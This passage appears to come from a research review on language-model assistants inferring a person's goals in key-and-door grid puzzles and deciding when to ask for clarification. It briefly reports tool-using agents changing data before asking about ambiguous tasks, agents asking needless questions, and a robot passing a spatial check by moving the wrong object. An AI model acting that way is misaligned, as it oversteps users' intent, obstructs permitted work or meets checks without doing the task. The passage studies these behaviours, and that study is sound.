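The comparison put it at several disadvantages:

- It saw only the last frame of the animation, whereas people watched the principal move.
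- It received no solved examples, while people had a tutorial and comprehension questions.
- The prompt asked for the most likely gem, but people could tick several. This makes it harder for GPT-4V to match the average human rating when the goal is uncertain, though it shouldn't lower the expected probability on the true gem.

The missing animation probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The words-only version of CLIPS had no information about the principal's movements and still gave the true gem a probability of 0.55, compared with GPT-4V's 0.29. But this version worked from an exact description of the grid, while GPT-4V had to read the grid from a picture.

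GPT-4V often misread the puzzle. In one sample answer, it took a request for the red key as a sign that the principal wanted the red gem, although a gem's colour is unrelated to which key it needs. In other answers, it referred to labels that weren't in the picture or put gems behind the wrong doors. Its explanations did respect the rule that a key opens a door of the same colour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suspected that a language model might do much better with a written description of the grid, including which places were connected. They didn't test this, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4V's errors came from misunderstanding the principal or misreading the map.

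The result also covers only one model, a public preview of GPT-4V. Zhi-Xuan's thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), still describes CLIPS as far more reliable at helping than language models on their own. Results from newer models weaken that claim, at least for inferring goals. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), Ying, Truong and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the likely goals in 30 two-player puzzles of the same family. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.36, while those of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, correlated at 0.81. The ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.73.

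The o3 result concerns goals, so it doesn't show whether the model would choose the right help. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its answers, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements, even where its ratings resembled people's. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad and colleagues tested newer models on choosing help, but with different puzzles. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have published the original 30 puzzles with the animations and code, so newer models could be tested on those too.

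## Do the errors come from reading the goal, from spatial reasoning or from planning?

When an assistant fetches the wrong key, it may have misread the grid, misjudged the principal's goal, misunderstood the words or planned the help badly. The comparisons between models and people mostly record which gem the assistant names and what help it chooses, which isn't enough to tell these errors apart. Studies of related tasks, which test the abilities more separately, suggest that language models make all four kinds of error, and that how often each occurs depends on the model and on how researchers describe the scene to it.

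### One wrong key, four causes

In this invented puzzle, D is a door and k is a key, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Both doors and both keys are blue, so either key opens either door.

```
g D . . . P . . D g
# # . # # # # . # #
# k . . A . . . k #
```

The principal has just walked two cells to the right and asks, "Can you bring me a key for that door?" They mean the right-hand door. Bringing the right-hand key to the principal at that door takes the assistant six steps, while bringing the left-hand key takes ten. Any of these errors could still make an assistant choose the left-hand key:

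- **Map error.** The assistant thinks the right-hand gap in the middle wall is closed. If it were, the right-hand key would take sixteen steps to deliver.
- **Goal error.** The assistant reads the map correctly but dismisses the principal's two steps as aimless and guesses that they want the left-hand gem.
- **Wording error.** The assistant notices where the principal is heading, but takes "that door" to mean the one further from the speaker and trusts the words over the walk.
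- **Planning error.** The assistant understands the map, the goal and the request, then picks the key nearest to itself. That key is three steps away instead of four, but the assistant forgot to count the delivery.

If asked which gem the principal wants, an assistant with a goal or wording error would name the left-hand gem, and one with a map or planning error would name the right-hand gem. The answer would not distinguish a goal error from a wording error, or a map error from a planning error.

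### Reading the grid

The clearest evidence about map errors comes from a benchmark without a principal, *MARBLE* (Jiang, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2025), which has since been updated with newer models. *MARBLE* tested two open-weight models on short and long versions of three spatial puzzles: assembling a cube, crossing a maze with moving corridors and rolling a block across a board. The models received a picture, sometimes with a written description of the current state. The table shows average success rates across the three puzzles.

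| Model | Short, with description | Long, with description | Short, picture only | Long, picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.7% | 28.5% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

Kimi-K2.6 could plan long solutions as well as short ones when it knew the state of the puzzle, but it could rarely work out that state from a picture. Gemma-4-31B had trouble with both planning and reading the picture. This supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-4V would have done better with a written description of the grid, although it can't show how much better.

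Writing the grid out as text doesn't always solve the problem. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of a game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions. When the model received the screen as a 64-by-64 table of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24. The table contains the whole layout, but the model has to work out which cells are connected, whereas a good description can state this directly. Banwait ran each format only once, so the exact numbers mean little.

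On a harder level, the same model failed with screenshots alone but succeeded in six actions when given a briefing on the objects, the rules and how things were connected. Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, was the obstacle. But the briefing also explained rules that players normally have to discover, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better perception.

### Inferring a goal from actions alone

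Taking away the instruction removes errors in interpreting its wording. In May 2026, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested four models without an instruction in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no solved examples. Each problem gave the model a formal description of a small world, its starting state, a list of possible goals and some of the actions somebody had taken. The worlds involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and running a dock with robots. Problems had about 14 possible goals on average, and the model had to give each one a probability.

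The researchers compared the models with a program that uses landmarks, the steps that anyone pursuing a particular goal must take. The program favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks complete. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was the top choice or tied for it.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions shown | 50% shown | All shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
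| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B led early partly because it named more goals per problem. When shown 10% of the actions, it named about five, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. There were 429 problems at each level where only some of the actions were shown, and 163 where all of them were.

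Gusmão and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's flat results as a failure to combine new evidence with what it already knows about such worlds. Some of the errors look more like trouble keeping track of objects. The final action completes the goal, so an observer who has seen every action and tracked the blocks correctly can check each candidate goal against the final arrangement. In one example, GPT-5.4 was given every action and still worked out the wrong ten-block stack. Qwen 3.5 often returned nothing, which also counted as a wrong answer. A model can therefore score low on goal recognition without being bad at understanding intentions.

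The models also generated very different amounts of text per problem. GPT-OSS-20B generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.4 about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. This difference may explain part of the ranking, and it fits the earlier result that o3, which reasons at length, matched people's judgements about goals much better than GPT-4o did.

### Teaching a model to infer goals

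In June 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, showed that a small model can learn this kind of inference without anyone labelling the correct goals. In their 10-by-10 grid, a simulated person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other, and nobody speaks. For the assistance task, training works as follows:

1. The model sees a picture of the grid and the person's moves so far. It proposes two possible goals and gives each a probability.
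2. A planning program calculates how likely those moves would be if the person had each goal.
3. A formula turns these likelihoods and the model's probabilities into a reward.
4. The training procedure compares 32 answers to the same situation and adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded ones more likely.

The reward is:

```
Σ qᵢ × log( P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ) )  −  Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ
```

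Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. The first sum rewards goals that explain the moves well. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy, which is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly. The total reward is highest when the model's probabilities match those Bayes' rule would give for the goals it listed.

For example, suppose the moves have a probability of 0.08 under goal A and 0.02 under goal B, and both goals were equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule gives A 80% and B 20%. Without the term for the equal priors, that answer scores −2.30, while giving A 100% or splitting evenly scores −2.53. The planning program does the same kind of inverse planning as CLIPS, but only during training. Afterwards, the model answers directly.

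Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 300 two-option questions and on 20 episodes in which a helper acted on a model's guesses. The speed-up is how much longer the simulated person would take without help.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with MindZero training | 95.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 39.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.0% |
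| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.7% | not tested |

Misread pictures probably explain only some of the errors. GPT-5.2 reached just 57.3% when the researchers gave it written coordinates and a text map as part of two other reasoning methods, while random guessing would score 50%.

Gemini-3-Flash answered the questions better than chance but gave no useful help. The questions are easier because they reveal one of the two objects and offer two choices for the other, while the helper has to identify the right pair out of 28. The researchers also report that the large models kept changing their guesses, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. An assistant can therefore make a reasonable guess and still fail to help if it acts on every new guess.

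The comparison favours MindZero because it trained on the same kind of simulated person that appeared in the test, and its prompt included the rule that this person always picks up the nearer object first. The other models didn't get that rule, and in the assistance test the large ones had to answer without extended reasoning. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to infer goals in one grid, but it shows less about what larger models could do with the same information.

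### The same goal in different words

An instruction's wording can cause errors even when the instruction is complete and has only one reading. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) studied three robot controllers in October 2026 and separately tested the language model that each one relies on. The language test covered ten goals, each worded in three ways. In one wording, the robot should move a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box. In another, it should move the bottle so that the box is to the left of the bottle. Both describe the same arrangement, but the second does so by giving the position of the box, which doesn't move.

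From text alone, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly interpreted all ten goals in the first wording but only four in the second. All six errors reversed the direction, interpreting the goal as moving the bottle to the left. The language model in Cosmos3-Edge got eight right in the first wording and four in the second. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B got all ten right in both wordings, but adding pictures and descriptions of the camera angles lowered its accuracy on the second wording to 89.9%.

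Mentioning the box first doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem. Both Qwen models correctly answered 16 further instructions, including some such as "Relative to the bowl, place the Rubik's cube to the left." These put the reference object first but don't require the model to reverse a direction. Cosmos3-Edge got some of them wrong.

The robots showed a similar pattern in 864 simulated runs, reaching the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points more often with the first wording. The gap was largest when the bottle had to go to the right of the box. The robots succeeded in 20 of 24 of those runs with one wording and 2 of 24 with the other. Abbas and colleagues caution that the language test doesn't prove that misreadings caused the failed runs. They also found that a robot passed the check for "cube behind the bowl" by moving the bowl. An assistant in a key puzzle could likewise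 choose the right key for the wrong reason.

A principal might ask for "the key with the door on its left" as easily as "the key to the right of the door", so puzzle designers should test both phrasings. Ten goals and three fairly small language models are too few to show how often larger assistants would confuse the two.

### Working out the request before planning

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, split the assistant's job into stages. Their method, FISER, works on HandMeThat, a text-based household benchmark. In one of their examples, a person has been putting books into a box and then asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" FISER handles such a request in up to three steps:

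1. It can first infer the part of the person's plan that needs help, such as getting all the books into the box.
2. It works out the specific task for the robot, such as handing over the book on the sofa.
3. It replaces the vague request with that task and plans the robot's actions.

HandMeThat has four levels. Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and a roughly 5-million-parameter model that they trained on the benchmark. The FISER columns leave out the optional first step.

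| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo, detailed prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, FISER | Small model | Small model, FISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the request is clear | 100% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 2: earlier actions reveal the goal | 80% | 25% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| 3: the choice of words also matters | 40% | 13% | 18% | 36% | 52% |
| 4: several answers remain possible | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 43% |

Level 1 requires only planning, so GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate there, about a fifth, is a rough estimate of how often its planning goes wrong. Its success rate was much lower on Level 2, which suggests that most of the additional failures came from errors in inferring the request. Among its Level 2 failures, 36% involved planning, 31% involved a wrong guess about the person's intention and 23% involved handing over something that was already in its place.

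Naming the task first helped GPT-4 Turbo on the unclear requests and made almost no difference on the clear ones. It isn't clear that splitting the job is what helped the small model, because FISER also gave it the correct task as an extra training signal. With that signal but without separate stages, the small model reached 73.7% on Level 2, compared with 74.0% with separate stages. Separation mattered more on Level 1, where it raised success from 74.3% to 89.0%. The optional first step raised success on Level 4 from 42.7% to 51.0% but lowered it on Level 1 from 89.0% to 72.0%.

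The small model also beat people on Levels 3 and 4. But it was trained on the benchmark's simulated people and could have learned their habits, so the result doesn't show that it interprets real people better than other people do.

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024), the longer version of the paper, used the true goal to remove irrelevant objects from the scene, which is close to giving the model the goal. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded more often as more of these objects were removed, but its success rate stayed below 85% even when only relevant objects were left. That is close to its Level 1 score, which again suggests planning errors in roughly a fifth of cases. Removing objects also makes the description shorter and easier to read, so the improvement doesn't come purely from knowing the goal.

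### Choosing a bad move despite good information

A model can also fail when it has the goal and apparently has enough information to act well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a 9-by-9 text maze with a key, a door and a marked goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but then moved that way.

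*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* analysed 3,194 decisions with probes, which are small programs used to read information from a model's internal activity. It then estimated how much worse each move was than the best move given that information, on a scale of values inferred from the model's own choices. The average shortfall was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. After reasoning, however, the probes identified the model's exact position in 13.1% of cases, down from 34.8%, and their accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60%.

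Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model act on the information it had without improving its representation of the maze. Okcu and colleagues tested only one model and one layout, and they note that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies breaks down the errors on key-and-door puzzles with instructions. Researchers could do so by running the same model on the same puzzles several times, each time giving it the correct answer for one thing it might have got wrong. In the invented puzzle above, a different combination of these aids would correct each kind of error.

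| Aid | Map error | Goal error | Wording error | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List which cells are connected | Fixed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Shorten the request to "Can you bring me a key?" | Remains | Remains | Fixed | Remains |
| Tell the assistant which gem the principal wants | Remains | Fixed | Fixed | Remains |
| Let a path planner choose the key for the gem the assistant names | Fixed | Remains | Remains | Fixed |

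Real models will make several errors at once. An assistant that misjudges the goal and also plans badly may improve only when it is both told which gem is the goal and given the planner, so the experiment should include combinations of aids. It should also include a version with extra text of similar length that contains no useful information, in case a longer prompt changes the results by itself. Giving human participants the same aids would show which ones narrow the gap between models and people.

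The choice of puzzles also matters, because telling the assistant the goal can't help it pick a better key if the same key is best for every plausible gem. The 30 puzzles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published would be a useful start but are probably too few. With one answer per puzzle, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a modest improvement could easily go undetected.

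Researchers could also have the assistant write down the map, the goal and the route, and then check each one. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly checks navigation agents' perception, memory, planning and decisions separately. This would take less work, but it isn't sufficient, because one model correctly reported where the walls were and still walked into them. Supplying the correct information and measuring the change in behaviour doesn't rely on the model's account of what it knows.

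## When should the assistant ask instead of guessing?

In the comparisons so far, the assistant usually had to act on its best guess, but in practice it could often ask the principal first. Questions and wrong guesses both take up the principal's time and attention, so whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a mistake would cause.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

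Suppose the principal says "Can you unlock the red door?" and there are two red doors. In this invented example, opening the wrong one costs 12 extra steps and asking "Which one?" costs 2. If the assistant is 70% sure which door the principal means, guessing wastes 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 steps on average, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure, guessing wastes only 1.2 steps on average, and the question isn't worth it. The general rule is to ask when:

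```
(1 − p) × L  >  c        or, rearranged,        p  <  1 − c / L
```

Here p is the probability that the assistant's preferred action is right, L is the number of steps lost if it is wrong, and c is the number of steps asking takes. If a wrong action loses 12 steps and asking takes 2, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than about 83% sure. The table shows how this threshold changes.

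| Steps lost by a mistake | Question costs 1 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% | Never ask |
| 12 | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| 40 | 97.5% | 95% | 90% |

With only two doors, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%. If a mistake adds only four steps, guessing wastes at most two steps on average, so a question that takes two steps is never worth asking. But opening the wrong door can use up a key and put the gem permanently out of reach. An assistant facing that risk should ask unless it is almost certain which door is right.

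The rule uses the probability that an action is right, so the assistant doesn't need to ask which gem the principal wants when one door leads to all the plausible ones.

The rule also assumes that the principal's answer always leads to the right door. If the answers are right only 95% of the time, and the assistant always follows them, the threshold falls from 83% to 78%. The assistant can also sometimes delay asking. If the routes to both doors start along the same corridor, it can walk down it, watch where the principal goes, and ask at the fork if it still needs to.

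### A GPT-4 assistant with instructions to ask

In *Gricean Norms*, Saad and colleagues tested an assistant, the Lamoid, that follows fixed rules for when to act and when to ask. The Lamoid is GPT-4 with a long prompt containing those rules. They took 25 grids from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and wrote 55 instructions for them. Before responding, the Lamoid had to classify each instruction by which of Grice's maxims, if any, it broke. The counts in the last column follow from the published precision and recall.

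| Kind of instruction | Number | What the prompt tells the Lamoid to do | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | Carry it out | 17 |
| Incomplete | 5 | Infer what is missing and act | 5 |
| Ambiguous | 13 | Ask, offering the best options | 13 |
| Invalid | 11 | Ask, offering valid alternatives | 11 |
| Irrelevant | 6 | Ask, offering relevant help | 6 |

The Lamoid labelled the other three clear instructions incomplete. Since it acts on incomplete instructions too, those mistakes alone wouldn't make it ask an unnecessary question. But 17 of the 30 instructions that called for a question were invalid or irrelevant, and these are fairly easy to recognise. The prompt lists every object on the grid, so the Lamoid can tell that there is no green key without working out what the principal wants.

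The researchers compared this version with one whose prompt left out the explanation of the maxims and the labels. They measured task accuracy as the share of the correct actions that the Lamoid chose.

| Measure | With Gricean norms | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 95.3% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy of the options offered in questions | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Average number of options offered | 2.55 | 2.70 |
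| Average length of a response, in characters | 228 | 401 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in task accuracy (p < 0.001), but the gap in the accuracy of the options is less certain (p = 0.064). The 20-point gap does not measure the benefit of asking, because both versions had worked examples that showed them how to ask, and the failures that Saad and colleagues describe are mostly failures to plan. In one, the version without norms brought a single red key when the principal needed two. In another, it brought a key for a red door that stood behind another door. The longer prompt also told the Lamoid to count the keys and doors on the way to the gem, which may have helped more than the Gricean norms did.

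No live partner took part, and the test ended with the Lamoid's response, so it never received or used an answer to its questions. The paper's first author scored all the responses alone and could probably tell the two versions apart, because only one printed the name of a maxim before its response.

Both versions also made errors that asking about the principal's wishes would not fix. GPT-4 was poor at finding efficient routes, so the researchers had it describe its actions in words instead of producing the moves directly, but this helped only partly. It also sometimes proposed actions that didn't fit the grid.

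### When movement answers the question

Whether an assistant needs to ask can depend on what it has seen. The prompt templates that Saad and colleagues published for the Lamoid contain the map, the principal's current position and one instruction, but not the principal's earlier moves. One rule in the prompt requires the Lamoid to ask when the principal says "unlock the red door" and two red doors are equally far away with a gem beyond them. Given only that information, asking seems to be the only sensible choice.

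In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad and colleagues tested a later assistant, Tomcat, which is also a language model with a prompt written for the puzzle. They ran it on GPT-4o and on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B. Unlike the Lamoid, Tomcat received the principal's movements. A typical prompt states that the principal walked right from one cell to another and then spoke. In one scenario, the principal says "Can you help me unlock the blue door there?" on a map with two blue doors. Given only those words, the assistant could reasonably ask which door the principal meant. But the principal's walk points to the blue door next to a red one, because those two doors together lead to a gem, so the researchers count opening that blue door as the right response.

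Suppose both doors start out equally likely and, as before, a mistake adds 12 steps and a question adds 2. To pass the 83% threshold, the walk has to be more than five times as likely for one door as for the other. If it is nine times as likely, the assistant is 90% sure and should act, but if it is only three times as likely, the assistant is 75% sure and should ask.

Saad and colleagues also had 52 people take the assistant's role. About 22% of those who saw the blue-door scenario misjudged the principal's goal, and a few opened the wrong door. A participant who knew that error rate and faced those penalties would have done slightly better by asking.

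The Lamoid's perfect score on ambiguous instructions shows that it could recognise ambiguity in the words and the map, but not that it could tell when a principal had already resolved the ambiguity by walking somewhere.

### False alarms

An assistant that asks about everything would catch every unclear instruction, but it would be tiresome to work with. Tomcat's results suggest this risk is real. Before helping, Tomcat had to label each of 20 instructions clear or unclear. Eight were clear, six were incomplete and six were ambiguous. Saad and colleagues used a two-example prompt, which gave Tomcat much the same information as the human participants received, and a seven-example prompt, which added worked reasoning and extra rules. The published precision and recall imply the following counts.

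| Model | Prompt | Unclear instructions labelled unclear | Clear instructions labelled unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Two-example | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | Seven-example | 12 of 12 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two-example | 11 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Seven-example | 11 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Two-example | 10 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Seven-example | 10 of 12 | 5 of 8 |

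With the two-example prompt, GPT-4o labelled every instruction unclear, so its labels didn't distinguish clear instructions from unclear ones. The other two models did slightly worse because they also missed one or two of the unclear instructions. The seven-example prompt reduced the false alarms, but with only 20 scenarios, chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.25 for GPT-4o). Saad and colleagues didn't ask the participants to label the instructions, so nobody knows how many false alarms people would have raised.

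Tomcat's labels didn't trigger questions in the study. If each one had, GPT-4o would have asked 20 questions with the two-example prompt and 17 with the seven-example prompt. At two steps per question, it would have used 40 and 34 steps respectively, including 16 and 10 on instructions that were already clear.

Whether this is too many depends on how well the assistant guesses. The next table uses the share of Saad and colleagues' scenarios in which GPT-4o and the human participants identified the right gem. It keeps the invented penalties of 12 steps for naming the wrong gem and 2 steps for asking a question, and it assumes that the answer to a question is always right.

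| Assistant | Right gem | Steps lost per scenario by always guessing | By always asking | By asking only when its guess would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two-example | 50% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, seven-example | 85% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| People | 80% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

With the two-example prompt, GPT-4o guessed so badly that asking every time would reduce the steps it lost by two thirds, even though its labels of which instructions were unclear were useless. With the seven-example prompt, always asking would lose slightly more steps than always guessing. Asking only about the 17 instructions it labelled unclear would lose at least 1.7 steps per scenario, which is hardly better. Most of the possible improvement depends on knowing which guesses are likely to be wrong, and the labels predicted that poorly.

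One problem with asking whenever an instruction is unclear is that the assistant may already know what to do. When the principal asks for a red key and also needs a yellow one, the instruction is unclear by Saad and colleagues' definition, but a good assistant still knows what to bring. The Lamoid's prompt avoids this problem by having it act on incomplete instructions. An assistant could go further by comparing the actions that suit each plausible goal and asking only when those actions differ enough to matter.

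### How often do newer agents ask?

Recent experiments on clarification mostly involve software agents, which use websites and other programs for someone. These agents run on far more capable models than the Lamoid did, and their mistakes can do more damage than opening the wrong door.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested tool-using agents on ambiguous tasks in which they should have asked a question before changing any data. In 192 of 495 runs (38.8%), the agent made a change first. In 281 it appeared to ask for clarification first, and in 22 it did neither. The test stopped at that first decision, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have used an answer well.

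The researchers also checked for unnecessary questions on clear tasks. They counted runs in which the agent changed nothing, failed the task and ended with a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this on 17.3% of clear tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on 2.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed the fewest clear tasks (81.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash the most (94.2%). These measures overlap because every run counted as an unnecessary question is also a failed task. A real user could have answered the question, so asking it would usually have just delayed the task.

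A high rate of asking is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent also asks about clear instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) reports results on both vague and clear instructions for an agent trained to decide when clarification is worthwhile. The agent asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Some other methods asked about as often but were much less accurate overall. In an extreme case from the Tomcat study, GPT-4o identified all the unclear instructions with the two-example prompt, but its labels were right only 60% of the time.

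By the rule above, an agent should also ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested something close to this with five agent configurations based on OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. It used 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, drawn from real incidents. The researchers varied how clear the request was, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage an error could do. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect on the agents' behaviour. Most cases of acting on the wrong target came from requests that, like "unlock the red door", left the target ambiguous.

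### Are the questions any use?

An agent can ask questions and still learn nothing useful. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks such as comparing products, ordering food and sending emails. A language model played the user. It rewrote each task's original instruction in the words of four different people, such as a retired person or a manager in a hurry, and sometimes left out requirements. The agent saw only the rewritten request but could ask up to five questions, and the simulated user could consult the original instruction when answering.

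Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents could have gotten the missing details by asking, but they asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, or about one for every five runs. Only 24% of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

Better questions would probably have recovered only some of the lost points. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent tried to do something the user had asked for and got it wrong. Li and colleagues also tried requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question, but this didn't make up for the lost points.

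Another 11.2% of the runs that lost points weren't really failures, because the user had told the agent to stop before some step and the scoring program marked the task as incomplete. In one, a user trying to hire a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer and failed the task, but the user rated the agent five out of five. A benchmark that scores only finished tasks can therefore penalise an agent for checking when the user wanted it to.

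Scoring can also hide lucky guesses. If two items on a website fit a request, an agent that picks one at random will be right half the time. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs, out of 112, in which agents used a website while receiving images from the user's point of view. The review checked whether the agent had received a clarifying answer before it chose, had seen enough to choose without one, or had still faced two plausible items that called for different choices. Grid studies could use the same distinction, because an assistant that opens the right one of two red doors may have understood the principal's walk or may have guessed.

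### Looking around instead of asking

Robots can also deal with an unclear request by gathering more information themselves. According to *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025), most robot controllers of its kind assume that their instructions are unambiguous and carry them out. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, describe a robot system called AIDE that searches instead. Given "I am thirsty", AIDE works out what kind of object would help and looks for one in the room. If it sees none, it picks a place where one might be, such as a fridge.

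On two sets of 200 pairs of instructions and images, AIDE produced a correct plan 83% and 88% of the time. When the object wasn't visible, its success rate was 64% and 65%. Searching works well here because many of the requests don't require a specific object. A cup or a bottle of water would do equally well for someone who is thirsty. Searching wouldn't help an assistant choose between two visible red doors, because the assistant lacks information about the principal.

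AIDE involves a person mainly after something has gone wrong. Xu and colleagues allowed human help and further searching in cases where the system's slower reasoning component had failed. This recovered 41.0% of the failures on one set and 42.3% on the other, or 27 of 65 cases in total. The experiment doesn't separate the person's contribution from that of the extra searching, or measure how much time the person spent.

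To get help at that stage, a system must also detect its own failure. AIDE's faster component, tested separately, detected 63.5% of its failures on one set and 57.1% on the other. A person would have had to spot the rest.

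## What happens when the partner is a live person?

The comparisons by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and by Saad and colleagues used scripted principals, which, unlike a live partner, couldn't point out that the assistant was heading for the wrong door. Scripts make those comparisons fair, but they leave out much of what happens when two people work together. A few studies have paired language models with live partners. Most are small and none uses keys and doors, but their results sometimes differ sharply from those with simulated partners.

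### What a script leaves out

The most obvious omission is correction by the principal. In the earlier example with two red doors, opening the wrong one wasted 12 steps and asking took 2, so the assistant had to be about 83% sure before guessing. Suppose instead that the principal speaks up after the assistant has taken two steps the wrong way. The assistant loses those two steps, two more walking back and perhaps two for the correction, or six in total. It then needs to be only about 67% sure before guessing. This lower threshold applies only if the principal notices the mistake before the assistant opens the door.

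People also adapt to their partners. After an assistant brings one key when two were needed, the principal may start saying "both red keys". The team improves even though the assistant is no better at inferring what the principal means, so an assistant that takes instructions literally can still get good results with an experienced partner. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, describe a less helpful kind of adaptation. In their experience with Overcooked-AI, a cooking game for testing teams of people and programs, an agent trained by playing with itself behaved so rigidly that people concentrated on not bumping into it.

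A live principal, unlike a script, can also change plans partway through the task. They might notice a shorter route, and then the key they asked for may no longer be the one they need.

The principal and the assistant can also misread each other. Suppose the principal asks for a red key but needs a yellow one too, and the assistant goes for the yellow key first because it is nearer. The principal may think the assistant has misheard and go to fetch the red key themselves. The assistant sees the principal walking away from the door and may start to think the principal wants a different gem. Its first guess was right, but the principal's reaction to its behaviour makes that guess look wrong. A scripted principal carries on as planned whatever the assistant does, so this can't happen.

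### Can a language model play the person?

Live participants are slow and expensive to recruit, so some researchers use language models in their place. In October 2025, Justus and Baber tested how well this works in a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters on a 5-by-5 grid each choose between a stag worth five points, which they can only catch together, and a hare worth one point, which either can catch alone. The best choice depends on what the other hunter is likely to do.

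The models received four distances, such as how far each hunter was from the stag, and answered "Stag" or "Hare". Across 15 layouts, Llama 3.1 70B's choices agreed with those of expert judges at a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58. Thirty people with little exposure to game theory, who had seen the same layouts in an earlier experiment, scored 0.07.

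Justus and Baber take this as support for using models as stand-ins for experts. It also suggests caution about using them as stand-ins for ordinary users, because real principals make choices that an expert would not, and an assistant has to cope with those choices. Adding a sentence such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt did shift the models' choices, but to use this method the experimenter has to know beforehand which differences between people matter.

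In a further experiment, ten people moved a hunter around the grid next to a scripted partner, without exchanging instructions, and the models then did the same. Some of the paths look alike, but the paper reports only a comparison by eye, with no measure of similarity.

Studies of cooperation games without a grid have found similar problems. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), simulated players varied less than real ones and followed different rules about when to cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested small open models in a repeated game where players either kept the same partner or changed partners. No model consistently matched both how often people cooperated and how they responded to changing partners. The response to changing partners matters here because scripted partners don't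 adapt to the other player.

Researchers can still use simulated people in place of live ones for some tests, such as rewording the same request in many ways or playing thousands of games to expose an assistant that breaks down when its partner does something unexpected. These tests don't show whether a real person would have become annoyed, stopped talking or felt understood.

### Feeling understood without scoring more

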